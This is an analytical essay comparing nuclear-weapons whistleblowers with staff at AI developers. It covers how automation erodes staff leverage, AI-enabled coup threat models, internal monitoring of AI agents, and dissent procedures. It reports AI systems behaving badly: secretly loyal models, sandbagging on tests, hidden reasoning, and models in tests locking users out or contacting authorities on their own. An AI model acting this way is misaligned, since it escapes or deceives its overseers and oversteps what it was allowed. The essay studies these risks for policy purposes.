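Nuclear weapons research is the closest historical parallel to the single employer Ruth would face. During the Second World War, almost everyone in America who knew how to design an atomic bomb worked for the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over in 1947, and a government ministry ran the Soviet programme. A bomb designer who fell out with one of these bodies could leave, but he couldn't do the same work for a competitor without becoming a traitor.

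### Joseph Rotblat's cover story

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the project's Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 with a British team led by James Chadwick. He had agreed to work on a bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one first. That March, as Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late in the year Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* dates Chadwick's news to November, but Rotblat insisted on October in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

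Chadwick told Rotblat that his release had to come from the intelligence staff, who had a thick dossier on him. Their agents had followed him for months and concluded that he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had recorded dates and details that he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

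Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. An obituary note in The New York Review of Books adds that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the truth. After a farewell party, he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat's colleagues heard only that he had gone home because he was worried about his wife, so his departure gave them no reason to reconsider their own work. Some might have been open to doing so, since many had also joined out of fear of Germany. When Rotblat later asked why they had stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the calculations would come out right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms at all, so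 telling his colleagues why he was leaving might not have changed much.

Rotblat himself had somewhere good to go. He returned to the University of Liverpool and took charge of its nuclear physics. According to the CERN Courier, he won a record government grant for a university to build a particle accelerator there. When he moved to medical physics at a London hospital, he did so by choice. Chadwick tried to dissuade him, warning that the Royal Society would never elect him, according to the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*. (It did, in 1995.)

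The Manhattan Project continued after Joseph Rotblat left. He didn't give a full account of his departure until 1985. The ban on discussing his reasons with colleagues doesn't explain all of the delay, because he said he had long been reluctant to talk about it.

### Two warnings from Chicago

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and advisers under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that America should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, reported this to scientists there. Some of them then formed their own committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

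Ten days later the group had a secret report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that America could not keep its monopoly, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science and nobody could corner the world's uranium. Having more bombs than an enemy would not make America safe either, because a surprise attack could destroy its cities first. Its safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and a sudden attack on Japan might destroy the trust this required. The group proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

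Franck and colleagues also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, America should delay the start of the race. Its own production was about to become much easier, and other countries would hurry once they knew that a bomb worked. They expected those countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though spies had helped.

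Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note that raised doubts about the recommendations but urged Stimson to study them (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). On 16 June the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that they could think of "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*). The Interim Committee reaffirmed its plans on 21 June. Five days later an aide summarised Franck's arguments for Stimson.

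The substance of the report reached the secretary of war, and very able physicists had considered the question. They may have been right, since a demonstration could have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved. But all four advisers held senior posts in the project, and secrecy ruled out asking anybody else. The scientists' low rank was not the whole problem, since Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, also failed when he asked for a preliminary warning to Japan on 27 June.

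Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had also been trying to reach the president directly. He had an appointment with Eleanor Roosevelt for May, but her office cancelled it after her husband died. The White House then sent him to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who refused to pass on his memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

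In July Szilard began a petition. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues at other sites that people were condemning ordinary Germans for not having protested against the Nazis. He softened the text as he revised it and ended up asking for much less than he wanted. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed it.

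The petition was hard to spread even inside the project. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, the military stopped people from circulating it, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Most of the project's workers couldn't have considered signing anyway, because Groves let them know only what they needed for their own jobs.

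Groves also insisted that the petition go through official channels, which meant it had to pass through him even though it opposed his plans. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, when an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

Groves was meanwhile looking for something to use against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had said at a 1943 meeting. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, Dannen notes in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1995). Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

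Szilard was famous and came through fairly unscathed, though he had little influence on nuclear policy afterwards. Many of his co-signers were junior staff with less protection. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few of them could continue in weapons work after the war, since many failed to get a security clearance and others objected to the work. Two official postwar lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they had left the project. Dannen infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists don't show how anyone used them.

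Some of the same scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it. He and his colleagues were campaigning for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors removed several passages with no technical content, including a fear that other nations would see America as "a nascent Germany". The rest appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May, and that summer Congress chose civilian control. Scientists had lobbied hard for it, and legislators could now question them in public. Many of the scientists had also returned to universities by then, so the end of secrecy was not the only change in their position.

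### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

The AEC, the civilian agency that Congress created, later had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its dangers. In 1963 it asked John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had helped produce plutonium during the war, to set up a programme on radiation and health at its Livermore laboratory in California. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, joined him.

In 1969 another scientist, Ernest Sternglass, claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American children. Tamplin checked the claim and estimated no more than about 4,000 deaths. According to him and Gofman, AEC officials liked the rebuttal but wanted him to leave out his own estimate. He refused, and Gofman backed him.

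The two men then turned to the official radiation limit. Federal guidance allowed the population to receive an average of 170 millirem a year from man-made sources other than medicine. They assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. For about 200 million Americans, the limit came to

0.17 rem × 200 million = 34 million person-rem a year

By early 1970 Gofman and Tamplin estimated that public exposure at the permitted limit would eventually cause about 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year, or roughly one for every 1,060 person-rem. They wanted to cut the limit to a tenth of its level. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit, and its experts disputed the calculation. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry didn't need such a high limit, it could operate under a lower one.

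Gofman and Tamplin took their case to an engineering conference in October 1969, to a Senate subcommittee in November, and to the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in January 1970. Soon afterwards Tamplin lost most of his research staff. The laboratory blamed its budget and priorities, while he and Gofman called it a reprisal. Gofman lost his research funding and left Livermore in 1973. He already had a professorship at Berkeley. Tamplin went to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was challenging the AEC over plutonium by early 1974.

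This time policy did change. In 1971 the AEC proposed design rules that would keep exposure near a typical reactor to about 5 millirem a year, compared with the existing limit of 500 for an individual. The following year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the 170-millirem guideline was unnecessarily high. Its best estimate was 6,000 deaths a year at that level, with a range of 3,000 to 15,000. By that estimate Gofman and Tamplin had overstated the danger about fivefold, but the committee agreed with them that the limit should be lower.

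Besides Gofman and Tamplin, the AEC faced pressure from Minnesota, which was already trying to impose stricter limits on a reactor in the state, and from a fast-growing environmental movement. By 1974 many people had complained that the AEC was policing an industry it was supposed to promote. That year Congress abolished the agency and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later set up a formal process for staff who disagree.

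### Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spent a decade objecting through official channels before he went outside them. In 1961 he sent Nikita Khrushchev a note against resuming nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him, in front of the assembled scientists, to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought would kill people for no purpose. The next year he urged his minister to revive a proposal for a treaty banning all but underground tests. The Soviet Union signed one within months, though the idea was not originally his and both superpowers had their own reasons to want it.

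In July 1967 Sakharov asked the Soviet leadership to take up an American proposal to limit missile defences, because he thought such defences would make nuclear war more likely. He also asked to discuss the issue in the Soviet press. They refused. The following spring he wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which warned of nuclear war and called for free debate and closer ties between the two systems. He left out military secrets. Readers passed typed copies around Moscow, and in July 1968 a Dutch newspaper published the essay, followed by the *New York Times*.

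The authorities barred Andrei Sakharov from the secret city where he had designed weapons, and he never worked on them again. In 1969 the Lebedev Physical Institute in Moscow hired him as a senior researcher, a modest post for someone of his standing, and his membership of the Academy of Sciences gave him a stipend for life. The job and the stipend gave him limited outside options, but both depended on the same state. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the state exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there until December 1986.

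The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Sakharov had argued for such limits, but so had the Americans, and Soviet leaders also had to consider the cost of these systems. There is no evidence that his essay persuaded them. His foreign readers could discuss his argument freely, but they had no say over Soviet weapons and no access to the programme. Their attention may have protected him, since the authorities sent many lesser-known dissidents to labour camps.

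### Jobs and audiences

| Dissenters | Work elsewhere | Independent audience | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | University physics in Britain | None at the time | None |
| Franck's committee and Szilard's co-signers | Mostly universities, after the war | None before Hiroshima | None on using the bomb |
| Gofman and Tamplin | A university and an environmental group | Congress, the press and the National Academy of Sciences | Much lower exposure near reactors |
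| Sakharov | Physics, in institutes of the same state | Foreign press, but no Soviet body | None clearly due to him |

Nearly all of these dissenters could earn a living as scientists elsewhere, but in most cases policy didn't change, so having an outside job was evidently not enough to change it. Rotblat had an excellent one, and his warning still reached nobody. The only clear policy change came where a legislature and independent scientists could hear the claim and examine the evidence for it.

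Gofman and Tamplin were also asking for much less than Franck and Szilard, who wanted a government at war to hold back a weapon on which it had spent about $2 billion. Reactors already operated far below the old limit, so a lower one cost the industry relatively little. An independent panel might well have agreed with Franck and Szilard in June 1945 and still failed to persuade the government.

None of the four cases involves someone who had an independent audience but nowhere else to work, so they can't show how far an audience would make up for the lack of another employer. Job prospects probably also affected who spoke out at all. Gofman had his professorship, and Szilard had an international reputation. The colleagues who told Rotblat they feared for their careers kept quiet.

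Unlike a private company, a state can also shut someone out of its own laboratories and those of its contractors at once by refusing a security clearance. In 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study but lost his say in weapons policy. A private monopoly could refuse to rehire Ruth, but it couldn't stop a government agency from consulting her.

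### How far nuclear physics resembles AI

As with the AI episodes, we know only about the dissenters whose stories came out. If Rotblat had died in 1950, the files might have led us to think he left only because he missed his wife. The four cases can show how an employer blocked a warning, but not how often that happened or how many more people would have spoken if they could have joined a competitor.

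Secrecy was also enforced much more harshly than it is at an AI company, which can't threaten to arrest Ruth for explaining why she resigned. Rotblat's case is therefore a poor guide to a private monopoly, but it may be a better one to a government project, even in peacetime, because weapons research stayed secret in both countries long after 1945.

AI skills are also useful to more employers than bomb design skills were, since few other employers needed a specialist in detonating plutonium. That should make dissent less frightening for Ruth than it was for a weapons designer. But when Rotblat left, he could go back to the frontier of nuclear physics because universities were still building the machines it required. No university could offer Ruth a similar return to frontier AI work.

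## Do staff keep any leverage once AI does the research?

The Manhattan Project could forbid Rotblat to explain why he was leaving, and it could file away Szilard's petition, but it couldn't build a bomb without physicists. It also had to tell many of them what they were building. Any employer of skilled people needs their work and has to show them the problem before they can do it. This gives staff power whether or not a competitor would hire them. They would lose much of that power if AI systems did the research, which could happen whether the industry had one developer or ten.

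In the earlier example, Ruth's managers accepted a delay costing 40 because she had a rival's offer and replacing her would have cost 50. Suppose an AI system can now run her tests, so that replacing her costs only 5. Her managers now refuse the delay, even though the rival still wants her and she would still go. If the rival then automates its testing too, it withdraws the offer, and Ruth loses her lateral move even though no company has merged or closed. Competition would still help her in one way, because a reporter with her table could ask the rival's remaining experts about it.

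But Ruth might have no table to show. She found 9 bad runs in 200 because she designed the task and read the logs. If an AI system runs 200,000 tests overnight and gives her a page of conclusions, she knows only what is on the page. Legal protection and job offers help only people who have noticed a danger.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that automation could remove one of the oldest checks on leaders, their need for other people's cooperation. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, go on strike or blow the whistle. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer have to persuade anyone. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson says that people trying to seize power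 can rarely be brazen about it because they need helpers. They have to offer a justification that a broad coalition will accept, and some of their helpers have ethical standards.

In one scenario, a developer's management replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The chief executive can then order the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, which may not break any law. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, until secretly loyal systems reach the government and the armed forces. Today this sabotage would take a lot of technical work and a colleague would probably notice, but once AI does the work, no other human needs to take part.

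The engineers in this story object, but they lose the argument before anyone gives a dangerous order. They have the most power while the company still needs them to build the AI that will replace them, but their worry sounds speculative then.

Fewer staff could also have access to the models. Forethought expects developers to restrict access to their most dangerous capabilities, even among employees, while a chief executive might demand unrestricted and unmonitored use. Once AI does the research, human researchers would no longer need the best models. The few people who still had access could hide how capable the systems were, even by telling a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

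Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. Their argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, though they don't expect full automation to happen suddenly. It also assumes that the AI systems obey their leader, or at least seem to. If they only seemed to, a leader who trusted them would already have got rid of the people most likely to warn him.

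Ruth can lose her influence even if nobody in this chain is planning a coup. A chief executive who only wants a release to stay on schedule also benefits if fewer people can refuse to sign the safety assessment.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the same reasoning to the state. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse clearly unlawful orders or carry them out very slowly. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. The inertia of large bureaucracies also limits leaders. AI systems could remove both checks, and few outsiders would be able to see how the government was using them. Contracts often bar AI suppliers from keeping data, legislatures often lack access and expertise, and much of the work is secret.

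If the government also ran the only frontier project, automation could remove people who might object, both among those who build the systems and among those who use them. Not all of that resistance is worth keeping, since officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Forethought favours work on AI systems that follow the law as well as their instructions. Such systems would carry out lawful orders quickly and refuse unlawful ones, but someone would still have to decide what they should do when officials disagree about what the law permits.

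### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents may be doing some work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

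People still steer much of the research. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people also set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 percent of this work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, with more than 90 percent at AL3 or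 above and none at AL5.

Both companies measured themselves, mostly with records that outsiders can't see. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says that public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026 and included staff interviews, came closer to an independent check. METR found that researchers used the company's models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that autonomous work might soon matter more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, citing confidentiality, and METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual (Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*).

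### How many people could still notice a danger?

None of these measures counts the people who could notice that something was wrong. Anthropic's 26 percent doesn't mean that 26 percent fewer people could notice a problem, because a person still supervises work at AL4. The number of potential witnesses at the company has probably grown. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior employees fell from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff after early 2025, but also that the whole company tripled in size in a year. If the technical staff tripled too, a team of 100 with 21 juniors, for example, would have become a team of 300 with 42.

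Hiring is changing faster than the workforce. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires, and about a third of machine-learning team managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. If this continues, fewer people will enter the field with habits and loyalties formed elsewhere.

Each person also sees a smaller share of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. At OpenAI, researchers ask one another for technical help less often than before, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Agents apparently fix those problems now. An engineer who used to hear about odd results while helping a colleague may no longer hear about them.

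Other AI systems do much of the monitoring instead of staff. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

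Suppose Ruth's 9 bad runs were among those 100,000 transcripts. If the system chose its 50 cases at random, a person would have less than a half-percent chance of seeing even one of the 9. It doesn't choose at random, so the chance would be far higher if the system could detect what was wrong with them, and could be close to zero if it couldn't. People could never have read 100,000 transcripts a week, so the monitors may well catch dangers Ruth would have missed. But her chance of seeing a new kind of danger would depend on how well somebody had taught the software to recognise it.

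A few outside evaluators could serve as additional independent observers. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Like employees, they would have to choose which of the agents' work to read.

### Could an AI system raise the alarm?

If AI systems do the work, they might also report what they see. Forethought suggests that software should automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour in government to a body outside the chain of command, such as a special court or a congressional committee. It also suggests that the government should log its AI use comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other systems can check. But researchers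 told Mills that advanced internal models hid their reasoning, which is a reason to doubt how long this will last.

A flagging system that officials have authorised differs from a model that decides on its own to call the police. Experiments in 2025 showed that some models would contact the authorities on their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published that May, describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing in an invented company. When it had access to email and other tools and was instructed to act boldly, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of a system or writing to journalists and law enforcement. In one case it told the US Food and Drug Administration that drug-trial data had been fabricated.

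In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged a wider range of misconduct and gave models ordinary work to do alongside it. How often models reported misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Reporting rose substantially when the instructions encouraged a model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Automated research usually consists of complicated tasks with many tools, so a model that reports fraud in a simple test might not report it in a real laboratory.

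In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in invented situations, and found that models also sometimes tried to expose plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Even a low error rate would produce many false reports at the scale of a frontier developer. Suppose an AI system reviews a million work sessions a month, 10 of which involve serious wrongdoing. If it reports 9 of those 10 and wrongly reports one in a thousand of the rest, a regulator would receive about 1,009 reports, and fewer than 1 percent of them would be genuine. The developer could filter the reports first, as Anthropic's internal monitoring does, but then the accused organisation would decide which accusations reached the regulator.

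People could also manipulate such a reporter. A competitor could plant false evidence to trigger an investigation. A leader with private access to the model could test thousands of explanations for a suspicious order on a copy of the model until one produced no report. He couldn't do this with Ruth. Forethought raises a similar concern that commanders might use AI to craft justifications that lead military AI systems to support a coup.

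Developers have mostly restricted unauthorised reporting by their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave, asks Claude to rule it out for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has made no arrangements for such reports. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, listed whistleblowing among the goals its models must not adopt for themselves. These policies are sensible while false reports are likely. The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier or an official might.

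But an AI's refusal can serve as a warning only if a person learns of it. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and the people running them found out only through a manual review three days later, according to a summary on Webull, an investment platform. Refusals may also fail to stop a leader. In the podcast interview, Davidson says that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

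The hardest problem is that whoever controls the project also trains the AI that would report misconduct. A chief executive who could give a model a secret loyalty could presumably also teach it to overlook his own conduct. Outsiders could then learn little more from the silence of a thousand copies than from the silence of one, because all the copies had the same training. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties if they could examine the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. A monitor built by a rival developer would be harder to corrupt, but under single-actor control there would be no comparable rival.

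A company would find it hard to hide an effort to stop its AI models from reporting wrongdoing while people still did the training. An engineer whose manager asked her to train a model not to report the chief executive's orders would have something specific to report herself. AI whistleblowers therefore protect the public best while enough human whistleblowers remain.

### Fewer people, each harder to replace

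Automation could also give the staff who stay more leverage. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose a research project involves 90 days of work that AI can do and 10 that people must do. If AI finishes its part in one day, the project takes 11 days, 10 of them human work. Each day that a reviewer refuses to approve the result then holds up about nine times as much research as before.

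Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today reports that the company's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If staff stopped responding, most of the agents' work would soon stop too, so a threat to resign would need far fewer signatures than OpenAI's staff collected in 2023.

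The reviewers could lose this advantage abruptly. If AI learned to do the last 10 days of the project, they would no longer be able to delay it. They might not see this coming, because until then they would be busier and more important than ever.

A small group is also easier to select for loyalty. The table shows the chance that at least one person speaks out, first if each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, and then if the leader has chosen people who each have a 1 percent chance. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone decides independently.

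| People who can see the danger | 5% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Almost certain | 98% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

Even very successful selection hardly changes the chance of a warning when there are 400 people, but with 40 it makes a probable warning improbable. Selection would also be much easier in a smaller team, since a chief executive can't know 400 employees well but can choose 10 or 40 personally, and could truthfully say that tighter security required a smaller team.

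Selecting staff for loyalty would still be unreliable. Rotblat's superiors let him into Los Alamos, and he left anyway. The qualities a company needs in its last few researchers may also make them less compliant. Anthropic's hiring managers, for example, now look for autonomy and judgement more than specific technical expertise. Ten people who work closely together can also compare their doubts more easily than 400 who barely know each other.

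Researchers can also discourage one another from objecting. In the podcast, Davidson recounts a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup. Each officer who stays silent makes it harder for the next to object, even if most of them privately oppose it. A leader could do the same with ten researchers, which would make the chance that any of them speaks up lower than the figure in the table.

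AI could help an outsider check the warning if one of them did speak. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. A reporter with Ruth's code and logs could therefore have a public model repeat her analysis, but couldn't rerun her test on a model that only her employer had.

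Staff may not have long to use their leverage. Forethought proposes a coalition of researchers at AI companies who would each pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, and cites their salaries as evidence that they currently have a lot of bargaining power. For their gains to outlast automation, they would have to win something the company couldn't easily take back, such as a legal duty or an outsider's right to inspect its models. A promise to consult them later would be worth little, because by then the company might not need their agreement.

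## What could keep warnings working inside a single project?

Staff in a merged project would need rights that still hold after they lose their bargaining power. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules for a project in which the US government has taken control of AGI development, without arguing for or against such a project. Her plan would let staff dispute a technical decision before a panel and stop a training run themselves. A board above the managers could refuse permission for the next step.

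### From objection to decision

Suppose Ruth works for this project, and her managers have again dismissed her finding of 9 bad runs in 200. She submits her table to a dissent channel open to contractors as well as civil servants. A surrogate argues her case, so the people judging it don't need to know her name. Three reviewers, ideally subject experts from outside her chain of command, then examine the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing them from the project's internal audit team. If Ruth thinks they haven't dealt with her concern, she can appeal.

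The surrogate might not keep her identity secret for long. If only one tester ran the logging task, anyone who sees the table can guess who made it. The auditors could avoid this by rerunning the task and giving the panel their own results, which would also show whether hers can be reproduced.

Many official channels only record objections. The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, ensures that leaders hear about policy disagreements but requires them to do very little in response. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of such channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that one former diplomat compared the Dissent Channel to a shredder. A channel like this would not help Ruth, because her managers have already heard her objection. She needs a resolution process, in which someone has to investigate and decide who is right.

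A panel can determine whether the model switches off its logging more easily than it can decide how much danger is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave the decision about acceptable danger to the Board. Congress would create this body, which would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership. Before the project trained a large new model, used it internally or gave it wider permissions, its technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the step is safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the Board agreed.

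This rule would help Ruth more than the panel would. Her managers would have to convince the Board that the model is safe, instead of her having to convince them that it is dangerous, and their argument would be incomplete while nine runs remained unexplained. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at times.

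The Board's value would depend on its members. They would have binding votes, unlike the physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting them from independent organisations such as METR, because the project might have absorbed most of the companies' own researchers. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the boards that oversee nuclear safety. But experts disagree far more about the dangers of AI than about those of reactors, so a president who wanted to move quickly could easily find qualified people who thought Ruth's concerns were unfounded.

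### Stopping a training run

A panel takes time, and Hastings-Woodhouse worries about dangers that could develop within hours. She would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, order a halt to a training run. The employee would need only a designated colleague to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while they held it, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

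The first pause in training would be short. Within the hour, the employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, they would report it within several more hours to the Board and a senior official in the executive branch. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the Board would make the final decision on whether training resumed.

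Other industries already trust junior workers to stop work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and many construction firms let workers stop a job they consider unsafe. But a fault in a car door is usually easy to see, while a strange result from an AI model might take weeks to explain. An AI project could easily grant a one-hour pause, but would find it harder to decide whether to extend the pause if nobody yet knew what had happened.

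The project could probably tolerate false alarms. Suppose staff halt a run by mistake 50 times a year, for an hour each time. The project loses 50 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.6 percent, plus the time needed to restart. A saboteur who stopped the run for an hour every day would waste about 4 percent of the year, and someone would surely notice within a week. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of sabotage and offers a weaker version, in which staff can only request a pause and a team must respond quickly. She thinks the immediate halt is more cautious because nobody can rule out a very fast loss of control.

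Ruth's model has already finished training, so halting the run would come too late. She would have to rely on the Board to refuse permission for the model's next use.

### The nuclear regulator's experience

The dissent channel copies the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC set up the process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident.

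NRC staff rarely file differing professional opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004. The agency has nearly 3,000 employees, so about one in a thousand files an opinion each year. Staff may settle most disputes informally, as the agency believes, or they may be afraid to file.

Ruth would most want to know how many of the 24 decisions favoured the person who had objected, but the agency's count doesn't include that. The agency surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. These answers are encouraging, but the survey missed anyone who had filed an opinion and then left.

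Other surveys were less favourable. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes one in which three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after making formal objections, and 63 percent felt excluded from work. The respondents had apparently used a related process for objecting to a document before managers sign it. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several objectors' ratings had fallen in the next review, but couldn't show that the objections were the reason.

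The fullest evidence is in an internal study of reprisal, which the agency released in redacted form with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 2015 survey, about 62 percent of employees said they would be willing to use one of the two processes and about 15 percent said they wouldn't. Of those unwilling, 82 percent feared negative consequences, or about one in eight of all respondents. Yet the study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Reprisal may have been rare, or victims may have seen no point in reporting it, since the agency had no specific procedure for investigating it. The share of employees who believed it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015.

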